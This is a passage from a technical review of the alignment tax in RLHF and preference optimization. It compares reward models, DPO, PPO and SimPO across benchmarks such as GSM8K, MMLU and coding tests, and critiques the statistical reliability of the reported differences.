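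The SFT checkpoint was then trained with PPO against each reward model for one pass over the UltraFeedback prompts. For "best of 16" in the table, the SFT checkpoint writes 16 answers to each problem and the reward model picks one, with no further training. The coding score is the average pass@10 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra test cases. The last column is the average of six categories that cover 11 benchmarks.

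| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K, best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Coding after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | 46.0 | 46.0 | 45.1 | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 |

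All four policies scored higher than the SFT checkpoint on GSM8K and on code, so there is no alignment tax on these benchmarks. Increasing the reward model from 13B to 70B added 5 points on GSM8K with UltraFeedback and half a point with the mixture. The evidence that a larger reward model helps mathematics therefore comes mostly from the UltraFeedback pair. In that pair, the overall average rose by 0.6 points, about 0.4 of which came from GSM8K, while coding fell by 0.4 points and MMLU by 0.6.

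The mixture lowered the GSM8K score by 2 points at 13B and by 6.5 at 70B. At 13B, it raised the RewardBench score by 19 points. Much of that rise came from the safety questions (52.2 to 85.9) and the chat questions (74.3 to 97.2), which have little to do with arithmetic. But the score on the reasoning questions, which are mostly about code, also rose by 13 points, and neither GSM8K nor coding scores improved.

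Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a policy based on Llama 3 8B. The SFT checkpoint scored 58.6 on reasoning, which is the average of GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. PPO with an 8B reward model lowered this to 57.0, and PPO with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model raised it to 60.8, so the choice of reward model determined whether there was a tax on reasoning. Coding fell slightly with both, from 56.4 to 55.9 with the 8B model and 55.0 with the 70B model.

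### Two hundred questions

Ivison and colleagues do not give the number of GSM8K questions they used, but their scores imply that it was 200. All 13 scores reported to one decimal place end in .0 or .5, as they must if each of 200 questions is worth half a point. With the full set of 1,319 questions, only about one score in five would end that way, and the chance of all 13 doing so would be about one in a billion. An earlier version of the same evaluation suite also drew 200 test questions at random to save time.

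On 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 5.0 points if the errors are independent. The 5-point gain from the larger reward model is ten questions, or one standard error, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much almost a third of the time. On the full test, the same gain would have been about 2.6 standard errors. Since both policies answered the same questions, the gain on 200 questions is probably more than one standard error, at 1.3 to 1.6 if they disagreed on 20% to 30% of them. The 12-point gain over the SFT checkpoint is more reliable, at 2.4 standard errors on 200 questions.

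Repeat runs would help, and the paper appears to include one. The 13B UltraFeedback set-up has an overall average of 61.7 in a comparison of batch sizes, but 62.2 in the main results. This difference of 0.5 is nearly as large as the 0.6 gain from the 70B reward model.

Ivison and colleagues also used different KL penalties for the two sizes. They set $\beta$ to 0.05 for the 13B reward models and 0.0325 for the 70B ones, because a weaker penalty had helped with the larger models in pilot runs but not with the smaller ones. The comparison is fair for a developer who would tune $\beta$ anyway, but some of the 5 points may come from the weaker penalty that works with a 70B reward model. When they lowered $\beta$ further, the win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 rose but the GSM8K score fell, which they describe as an alignment tax.

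Training length matters in a similar way. When training with the 70B UltraFeedback model continued for three passes over the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 kept improving and MMLU stayed flat, but GSM8K peaked at the end of the first pass and then declined. The 58.0 in the table comes from that peak.

### Picking good answers and training on them

The best-of-16 column tests more directly whether a reward model can recognize a correct solution, since all four reward models selected from the same answers. The larger models scored about 7 points higher, while training on the mixture made practically no difference. The 70B mixture model scored highest on GSM8K, at 67.5%, but the policy trained with it reached only 51.5%, 6.5 points below the policy trained with the 70B UltraFeedback model.

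Weak reasoning about the SFT checkpoint's answers cannot explain that gap. If the gap is real (it is 1.3 standard errors), the two reward models must differ on the answers that the policy wrote later in training. A reward model trained on votes, chat preferences and AI feedback may give high scores to some qualities unrelated to correctness.

The gap between selection and training is even wider on code. The SFT checkpoint solved 19.3% of HumanEval+ with one program per problem. Best-of-16 selection raised this to 29.3% with either 13B reward model, and to 37.2% and 35.4% with the 70B reward models. After PPO, however, coding scores hardly depend on the reward model's size. This may be partly because they are measured by pass@10, which rises little when a policy only learns to produce its good programs more often.

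*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar split in creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, at every size, than judges that gave only a verdict. In seven of eight matched settings, however, policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from a 32B reference judge. Increasing judge size still helped, even beyond the size of the policy. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so written reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

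### Fourteen sets of preferences

Ivison and colleagues also trained the SFT checkpoint with DPO separately on each of 14 existing preference datasets. In these runs, the people or models that labelled the pairs take the place of the reward model. The table is sorted by coding score.

| Dataset | Source of data | MMLU | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800k | Human | 55.3 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
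| HelpSteer | Human | 55.2 | 48.2 | 46.5 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 55.6 | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 55.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Orca pairs | Synthetic | 55.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 55.4 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | Synthetic | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 |
| *SFT checkpoint* | – | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 |
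| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 55.3 | 49.1 | 43.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 55.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 55.3 | 47.8 | 43.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 55.4 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 55.7 | 46.8 | 39.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 |

MMLU scores vary by at most a point across the table, while coding scores vary by nine. Both coding tests are small, so the standard error of a difference in coding scores is around 3 points. None of the gains exceeds that, but the 7.4-point drop with Chatbot Arena 2024 does. That drop is the most extreme of 14 results, so some of it is probably luck.

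The kind of labeller does not predict the tax. Both Chatbot Arena datasets contain votes from visitors to the same website, who choose between two chatbots' answers, yet they led to coding scores 8 points apart. AlpacaFarm's human and GPT-4 labels led to almost the same coding score. The two UltraFeedback rows come closest to changing only the preference model, because they draw on the same pool of answers. One ranks the answers by GPT-4's overall score, and the other by the average of its ratings on separate qualities. The averaged ratings gave 2.1 points more on reasoning and 0.6 less on coding, which is within the noise.

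Labels based on correctness did not stand out either. PRM800k, which labels correct solutions as preferred and incorrect ones as rejected, raised reasoning by only 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for UltraFeedback's averaged ratings. But PRM800k is about a ninth of UltraFeedback's size, so this is weak evidence about correctness labels in general.

The training method had a clearer effect. For five of the datasets, Ivison and colleagues also trained a 13B reward model on the same pairs and ran PPO with it. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning. With samples of equal size (60,908 pairs), training on Nectar gave a coding score of 39.0 under DPO and 45.6 under PPO. All five PPO models scored between 45.6 and 47.7 on coding, above the SFT checkpoint. The coding taxes in the table therefore reflect the combination of a dataset with DPO, and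 may not reappear when the same preferences are used to train a reward model for PPO.

### Why MMLU hardly moves

GSM8K scores vary more than MMLU scores partly because the GSM8K sample has fewer questions. MMLU has about seventy times as many, and its standard error at this level of accuracy is 0.4 points. If preference training flipped answers at random, equally often on both tests, the GSM8K scores would still scatter about eight times as widely as the MMLU scores.

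The content of the test matters too, because Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure knowledge acquired in pretraining, and preference pairs teach little law or chemistry that the model did not already know. Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference training on public data is better at teaching style than facts. Some evidence from inside the models supports this view. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du (2025) compared models before and after post-training and found that it had not changed where they store factual knowledge, although their representations of that knowledge had adapted.

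The scoring method also makes MMLU scores less likely to change. Ivison and colleagues used the official script, which scores the most probable answer letter rather than a written answer. A reward model may teach the policy to write longer responses or use more headings, but this affects the score only if a different letter becomes the most probable. A GSM8K solution, by contrast, has many steps, and training can change any of them.

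A fourth explanation is that PPO trains the policy on its own answers, which it already gives with some probability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. As the model improved on the new task, its scores on older abilities, including MMLU and HumanEval, stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was larger the further the model had moved from its starting point, measured as KL divergence on the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs. The two results are compatible because a model trained on its own answers tends to stay close to its starting point even without a penalty.

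Both groups rewarded correct answers and used no preference model, so their results are evidence about the training method. The method cannot fully explain Tülu's flat MMLU scores, because MMLU also stayed flat in the 14 DPO runs, which learned from existing answers, mostly written by other models or by people.

### Mathematics prompts and the reward model

PPO needs prompts but no reference answers, so a developer can choose prompts that target a particular test. Ivison and colleagues tried this with problems from GSM8K's training set and with math questions drawn mainly from chatbot conversation logs. For comparison, they also used 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. They ran PPO on each set with each of the four reward models.

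The result depended on the reward model. With GSM8K problems and a 70B reward model, the best policy reached 62%, 16 points and more than three standard errors above the SFT checkpoint. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, training on either mathematical set produced a worse policy than training on UltraFeedback prompts. The 13B mixture and 70B UltraFeedback reward models also gave poor results with the questions from mixed sources. Of the four, only the 70B mixture model avoided these problems, so its broader data may have been useful after all when the prompts were mathematical.

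Ivison and colleagues suspect that the weaker reward models generalize badly to prompts unlike those in their training data. This fits a finding in *RewardBench 2* (2025) that PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model's training prompts or base model did not match the policy's.

A milder version of the idea did not work. "Unpacking DPO and PPO" mixed 20,000 math and 20,000 coding prompts into UltraFeedback, then sampled the pool down to UltraFeedback's original size of 60,908.

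| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts | Coding, UltraFeedback prompts | Coding, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 43.8 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 | 52.0 | 46.1 | 44.9 |

The GSM8K changes of 0.5 to 1.5 points are one to three questions. Ivison and colleagues think that UltraFeedback was already varied enough.

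The mixed-prompt runs are more useful as a second measurement of the reward models. Averaged over four comparisons, moving from 13B to 70B raised GSM8K by 2.3 points and coding by 0.2. Moving from UltraFeedback to the mixture lowered GSM8K by 4.3 points and coding by 2.4, and the drop appeared in every comparison. The evidence that broader data hurts these scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that larger reward models help, although most of the paper's discussion is about the benefit of size. These averages come from only four reward models, though, and a flaw in one would affect both policies trained with it.

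A likely cause is that weaker datasets diluted the mixture. StackExchange and HH-RLHF make up almost half of it, and PPO with reward models trained on each alone gave reasoning scores of 47.8 and 48.6 respectively, against 52.0 for UltraFeedback. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the StackExchange data is noisy, and suggest that the 70B model had more capacity to fit the noise.

Changing the prompts can also lower scores far more than any reward model in these tables. With the Llama 3 policy and the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, switching to the mixed prompts cut the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6 and the coding score from 55.0 to 48.2. The paper does not explain these drops.

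Later work at ByteDance also suggests that results depend on the reward. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added five million prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. For about 90% of the new prompts, their generative reward model rated the answers above the reference answer, but on inspection many of these answers were worse. Results improved when they kept the prompts with the lowest scores and trained first on code and mathematics, where they could check answers against unit tests or known solutions.

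### A second test of reward-model size

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested reward-model size on a newer policy, GLM4-9B from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, about 60% of which was mathematics and code. On problems with a definite answer, they trained the reward models to predict whether a solution was correct, which is a more direct training signal for reasoning than anything in UltraFeedback.

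They trained the policy with PPO and with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt and so doesn't need PPO's separate value model. The policy generated either 4 or 16 answers per prompt. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming problems.

| Method, answers per prompt | Reward model | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU |
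|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| PPO, 4 | 9B | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 |
| PPO, 4 | 32B | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 |
| GRPO, 4 | 9B | 51.5 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 86.1 | 70.3 |
| GRPO, 4 | 32B | 52.8 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 86.9 | 72.0 |
| PPO, 16 | 9B | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 |
| PPO, 16 | 32B | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 |
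| GRPO, 16 | 9B | 52.6 | 31.7 | 22.8 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| GRPO, 16 | 32B | 52.7 | 33.9 | 24.5 | 87.0 | 71.4 |

The larger reward model did better in all 16 comparisons on the first four tests, by an average of 1.0 points on MATH, 1.9 on GPQA, 1.5 on LiveCodeBench and 1.2 on GSM8K. Each average is small relative to its sampling error, and all depend on one pair of reward models, but the consistency is better evidence than the single 5-point gap in the Tülu experiment. As with Tülu, the trained policies improved much less than best-of-N selection with the same reward models would suggest.

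In both studies, a larger reward model helped mathematics a little. Their results differ on code, where Tülu showed no benefit. Hou and colleagues trained their reward models on code with correctness labels and scored one program per problem, and either difference could explain this. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reported results similar to Tülu's. A 72B reward model gave about 3% higher accuracy than a 7B one on the mathematics competition AIME 2025, and code scores stayed within 1%.

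MMLU changed more than it did for Tülu. With PPO and the 32B reward model, it fell 1.0 point below the SFT checkpoint at 4 answers per prompt and 2.0 points at 16. On the full test, 2 points is more than three standard errors. Hou and colleagues write that MMLU depends heavily on pretraining and that the larger reward model incurs more alignment tax as the number of answers grows. But with GRPO, the same reward model left MMLU at 72.0 and 71.4, which is no tax, so the reward model cannot be the only cause. GRPO also moved the policy further from the SFT checkpoint than PPO did, although Shenfeld and colleagues would predict the opposite from GRPO's smaller MMLU loss.

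Hou and colleagues used a 200B reward model only in a separate experiment on policy size, and did not report its results on individual benchmarks. Larger policies gained less in that experiment. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 for the 200B policy.

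## SimPO (2024): changing the model that labels the training pairs

In the experiments so far, preference training mostly raised GSM8K scores, but *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reported large losses. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, with nine methods, once on pairs labelled by a small preference model and once on pairs labelled by a much larger one. Every resulting model scored lower on GSM8K than before training, by up to 25 points. Seven of the nine methods lost less with the larger labeller, which reduced the average loss across all nine by 2.6 points. Halving the learning rate for one method, with the labeller unchanged, reduced its loss by almost 20 points.

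### The objective

SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, is a variant of DPO that needs no reference checkpoint. DPO rewards an answer for how much more probable it has become since training began. SimPO uses the answer's current log-probability, averaged over its $|y|$ tokens, and minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

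The averaging matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. An answer of 100 tokens with a total of −50 is more probable than one of 200 tokens with a total of −80, but its average per token is lower (−0.5 against −0.4). When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the policy wrote long, repetitive text.

The target margin $\gamma$ sets how far the preferred answer must lead the rejected one. The sigmoid reaches one half when their average log-probabilities per token differ by $\gamma/\beta$. In the first round of training, with $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1.4$, this difference was 0.56, so the preferred answer's tokens had to be about 1.75 times as probable as the rejected answer's, on geometric average.

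The SimPO loss doesn't keep the policy close to its starting checkpoint, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied prompts to do that. They measured a fairly small KL divergence in their runs, but warn that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

The loss function also depends only on the gap between the two answers. A policy can widen the gap by making the rejected answer much less probable, even if the preferred answer becomes less probable too. Meng and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the lower math scores, since a right and a wrong solution may differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5".

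### Two labellers and nine methods

Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. A second model, the labeller, marked the best answer as preferred and the worst as rejected, and each method then made one training pass over these pairs. The first labeller was PairRM, a pairwise preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. In July 2024 Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and their research group, Princeton NLP, released the relabelled data.

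The table gives accuracy in percent, with five worked examples in the prompt. The last four methods include an SFT term, which rewards the policy for keeping the preferred answer probable. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Method | GSM8K, PairRM | GSM8K, ArmoRM | Change | MMLU, PairRM | MMLU, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | 68.7 | 68.7 | – | 67.1 | 67.1 |
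| SimPO | 50.7 | 55.7 | +4.9 | 65.6 | 66.5 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 54.5 | +4.7 | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| R-DPO | 43.9 | 53.0 | +9.1 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| KTO | 57.0 | 66.4 | +9.4 | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| IPO | 58.2 | 56.3 | −1.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
| ORPO | 64.6 | 66.7 | +2.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| CPO | 67.4 | 67.8 | +0.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 66.6 | 68.2 | +1.7 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| RRHF | 66.1 | 58.7 | −7.4 | 67.2 | 66.6 |

The standard error of a GSM8K difference here is about 1.9 points. The improvements for SimPO and DPO are therefore about 2.5 standard errors, and those for KTO and R-DPO are almost five. RRHF's score fell by four standard errors. MMLU changed by less than a point in every row, which is within the noise.

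The choice of training method mattered more than the choice of labeller. With PairRM's labels, the best and worst methods were 23.5 points apart on GSM8K, while the largest effect of the labeller was 9.4 points. With ArmoRM's labels, adding an SFT term to SimPO raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but cut its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

A tax can also occur without PairRM. When Meng and colleagues trained an SFT checkpoint of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's original answers and labels, its GSM8K score fell from 46.3 to 38.7 with DPO and to 31.5 with SimPO, but rose to 50.0 with ORPO. Training on PairRM's labels does not always cause a tax, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 40.5 before DPO on those labels and 40.3 after.

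A longer run on that same Mistral model did show a decline. In *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, He, Yuan and Gu (2024) trained it for three rounds of DPO with PairRM as labeller. They tested it on MT-Bench, a chat test on which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. The average over five general subjects was 9.14 both before and after training, but the average over all eight subjects fell from 7.64 to 7.43. The average over the other three (mathematics, coding and reasoning) must therefore have fallen from about 5.1 to 4.6. The researchers point out that UltraFeedback is not designed for mathematics or code and that the model was never shown correct answers. However, the three subjects have only about 30 questions between them, and there was no second labeller for comparison.

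### Where only the labeller changed

When Meng and colleagues changed the labeller for SimPO, they also raised $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3, which lowered the required gap $\gamma/\beta$ from 0.56 to 0.30. They had found in a separate experiment on Mistral that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting checkpoint. The higher GSM8K score may therefore be due entirely to the new settings rather than to ArmoRM's labels.

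The other eight methods are harder to judge because Meng and colleagues tuned each one separately but list only the ranges of settings they searched. If they used the same settings for both labellers, DPO's 4.7-point difference is a fairly clean estimate of the labeller's effect. RRHF's large drop casts doubt on whether they did. They tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10 for RRHF's SFT term, and a lower weight in the second round could explain the drop.

 

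### Correct answers that the scorer marks wrong

The policies may have lost some points because they present their answers differently. The scores in the table come from few-shot completion, in which the model continues a prompt containing five solved problems followed by a new one. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash marks and the final number, and a strict scorer looks for a number in that position.

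Suppose a problem asks how many eggs are left from 16 after someone eats 3 and bakes with 4. A strict scorer accepts a solution that ends in "#### 9". A policy trained to please readers might end with "She has **9 eggs** left.", which is correct but gets marked wrong because it has no hash marks. A lenient scorer that takes the last number in the text would accept both.

Zero-shot chat scoring gives the model no solved examples. It presents the problem as a user's message, in the chat format the model was trained on, with instructions on how to state the answer. Meng and colleagues used the ZeroEval test suite, which asks for the reasoning and the answer in JSON, a structured text format. A policy can therefore still lose points for its format, in this case by not returning the requested JSON.

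The policy that Meng and colleagues trained with SimPO and ArmoRM has scores from both procedures:

| Test | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, five examples | 68.7 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| GSM8K, zero-shot chat | 78.5 | 57.4 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, five examples | 67.1 | 66.5 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, zero-shot chat | 61.7 | 54.9 | 6.8 |

The GSM8K tax grew by 8 points under chat scoring, so strict extraction in the few-shot test is unlikely to have caused all of it. On MMLU, the policy lost almost nothing when the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 6.8 points when it had to write an answer. This suggests that the policy kept most of its knowledge but got worse at reasoning in writing, at following the format, or both. Meng and colleagues suggest that a mismatch of chat templates may be one cause, but they did not sort the wrong answers by type.

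Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured the loss in accuracy separately on three kinds of task. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times, with different random seeds, using a length-normalized form of DPO with an SFT term. Unlike SimPO, this objective keeps a reference checkpoint. Each test had 160 questions about company filings. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on extracting details from a passage, by 3.5 on writing a tool call in JSON, and by 30.2 on routing, where the model must reply with one of five labels.

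Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 61.6%. The policy had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%. The drop in routing accuracy was mostly real. At the end of training, 25.8% of the replies were valid labels for the wrong category, and 10.6% were not valid labels. Invalid labels peaked at 19.6% in mid-training and then became rarer, while wrong categories kept increasing.

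Most of Yuan's training pairs favoured long analytical answers, the kind least like a bare label. That may be why performance fell most on routing, but three tasks are too few to confirm it. The results still show that an alignment tax can include both kinds of error, and that the mix can change during training.

### Training strength

Training can also make a policy less accurate by changing it too much, whichever preference model labelled the pairs. After users reported poor GSM8K and MMLU results, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several learning rates, which set the size of each update. They also trained Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-it on pairs that ArmoRM labelled. The benchmark scores below are from zero-shot chat.

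| Policy | Learning rate (×10⁻⁷) | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3-8B-Instruct* | – | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO | 4 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO | 5 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO | 10 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| *Gemma-2-9B-it* | – | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| DPO | – | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| SimPO | 6 | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| SimPO | 8 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| SimPO | 10 | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

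For Llama, doubling the learning rate from 5 to 10 lowered GSM8K by 19.6 points, about four times the effect of changing the labeller for SimPO. Gemma had no GSM8K tax at any of the three rates. So with the same preference model, Llama had a tax of 21 points and Gemma had none. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two starting models but don't identify it.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* varies strength without any retraining. Its authors added one trainable layer to an SFT checkpoint and trained that layer with DPO on UltraFeedback. When the model writes, it computes scores for the next token (logits) with and without the new layer and combines them:

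$$\text{logits}=\lambda\,h_{\text{trained}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{start}}.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the SFT checkpoint, and $\lambda=1$ gives the trained policy. Values above 1 amplify the changes made by training, which approximates dividing $\beta$ by $\lambda$. The preference labels are the same for every value of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
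|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.0 | 3.6 | 82.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 60.1 | 14.0 | 77.8 | 30.5 |
| 1 | 60.7 | 24.4 | 72.7 | 45.1 |
| 1.5 | 57.9 | 29.8 | 69.0 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 54.7 | 34.3 | 65.5 | 50.3 |

Llama gains 3.6 points at $\lambda=1$ but has a tax of 2.3 at $\lambda=2$, so changing the strength alone can turn a gain into a tax. Qwen loses accuracy at every step, and between $\lambda=1.5$ and $\lambda=2$ it drops another 3.5 points on GSM8K with no improvement in chat. Answer format could also contribute, because these are zero-shot scores from a standard test suite and nobody separated formatting errors from reasoning errors.

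In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7B models with DPO at 13 values of $\beta$. Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy peaked at $\beta=0.02$, where the model did poorly on separate logic probes, which measure whether it gives a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. Pollanen calls this logic result strongly negative, but the published value is −0.02, and the score combines only three probes. Near some settings, the score's sign also changed with the random seed. These results are weak evidence of a loss of logical ability that GSM8K doesn't detect, but the dependence on seed is a good reason to distrust comparisons based on one run per setting, including those between PairRM and ArmoRM.

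Pollanen also treats a larger $\beta$ as stronger training, the reverse of its usual role in the KL penalty. In one test, training for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.02$ and then 200 at $\beta = 0.01$ gave worse logic scores than 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$ alone. Pollanen interprets this as lasting damage from the higher setting, but the model with the worse scores also trained for twice as long.

### How a new preference model changes the strength

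Under PPO, the optimal policy depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$. If two reward models rank all answers the same way, but the gaps between one model's scores are twice as large, using that model has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the earlier example, where the checkpoint solves a problem 60% of the time, doubling the half-point gap at $\beta=0.5$ moves the final accuracy from 80% to 92% if the right answer has the higher score, and from 36% to 17% if the wrong one does. The two reward models would get the same result on a test that only counts correct rankings.

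DPO and SimPO discard the scores once the labeller has picked the pairs, so the spacing between scores has no direct effect, but the consistency of the labels does. If a recognizable kind of answer wins 60% of its comparisons, DPO's loss is smallest at a margin of $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. If it wins 90%, the best margin is 2.20, more than five times as large. A more consistent labeller can therefore move the policy further at the same $\beta$, whether it rewards correct reasoning or bullet points. Retuning $\beta$ or the learning rate also changes how far the policy moves.

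However, training strength is unlikely to explain all of ArmoRM's advantage. In the tables above, stronger training usually raised chat scores and lowered GSM8K scores. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM improved all nine methods on AlpacaEval 2, and seven of them also improved on GSM8K. DPO gained 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.7 on GSM8K. Weaker training could produce both improvements only if the PairRM policies had already been trained past the point where chat quality stops rising.

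### Averaging the weights from before and after training

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested a simple way to reduce the strength after training. They averaged each weight of the starting checkpoint $\theta_0$ with the corresponding weight of the trained policy $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta.$$

Each value of $\alpha$ gives a model with its own reward and benchmark score. Plotting score against reward gives a curve that shows how much accuracy the model loses at each level of reward, and a better remedy has a higher curve.

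Lin and colleagues worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, which they repeatedly fine-tuned on the best of several sampled answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping, penalties on weight changes and training only a small set of added weights. They report similar conclusions for a KL penalty under PPO. Replaying pretraining text did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even when they used four times as much pretraining text as preference data.

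They recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which by their formula keeps a fifth of the change from training, and report that it reduces the alignment tax without lowering the reward. Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both reward and benchmark scores. They attribute this to chat and the benchmark tasks sharing low-level features, such as representations of words, so the two models' versions of those features can complement each other.

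A refined version divides the layers into three blocks and chooses a separate ratio for each. On Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-trained chat model, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. Lin and colleagues did not test GSM8K or code.

The logit blending in *Flexible Realignment* (2025) is a similar method, and its evaluation includes GSM8K. For Qwen, $\lambda=0.5$ removes about half of the tax seen at $\lambda=1$ and keeps about 60% of the improvement on Arena-Hard. This is a useful compromise, but it loses some chat quality, unlike the best results from weight averaging.

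Such curves would also allow a fairer comparison of preference models, at equal chat quality instead of equal settings. In one rough match from Meng and colleagues' results, SimPO reached 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with PairRM, and 44.6% with ArmoRM at half the learning rate. The GSM8K tax was 18.0 points with PairRM and 1.5 with ArmoRM. The PairRM figure comes from few-shot completion and the ArmoRM figure from zero-shot chat. This difference in format probably does not explain the gap, because chat scoring gave the larger tax for the one policy tested both ways. A better labeller may help mainly by letting developers reach the same chat quality with gentler training.

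## POLAR (2025): seven reward models compared on the same policies

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, ran a much broader comparison than those above. They used PPO to train four policies against each of seven reward models and tested the results on 20 benchmarks. Five of the reward models were conventional, and on tests of mathematics, code and knowledge they left the policy below its starting score in more than half of cases. The damage depended on the policy as well as the reward model. Training against InternLM2-7B, for example, lowered one policy's MBPP score by 5.8 points and raised another's by 6.6. The other two reward models, called POLAR, caused almost no tax, but they scored answers using reference answers from stronger models, which the conventional ones did not use.

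### Five conventional reward models

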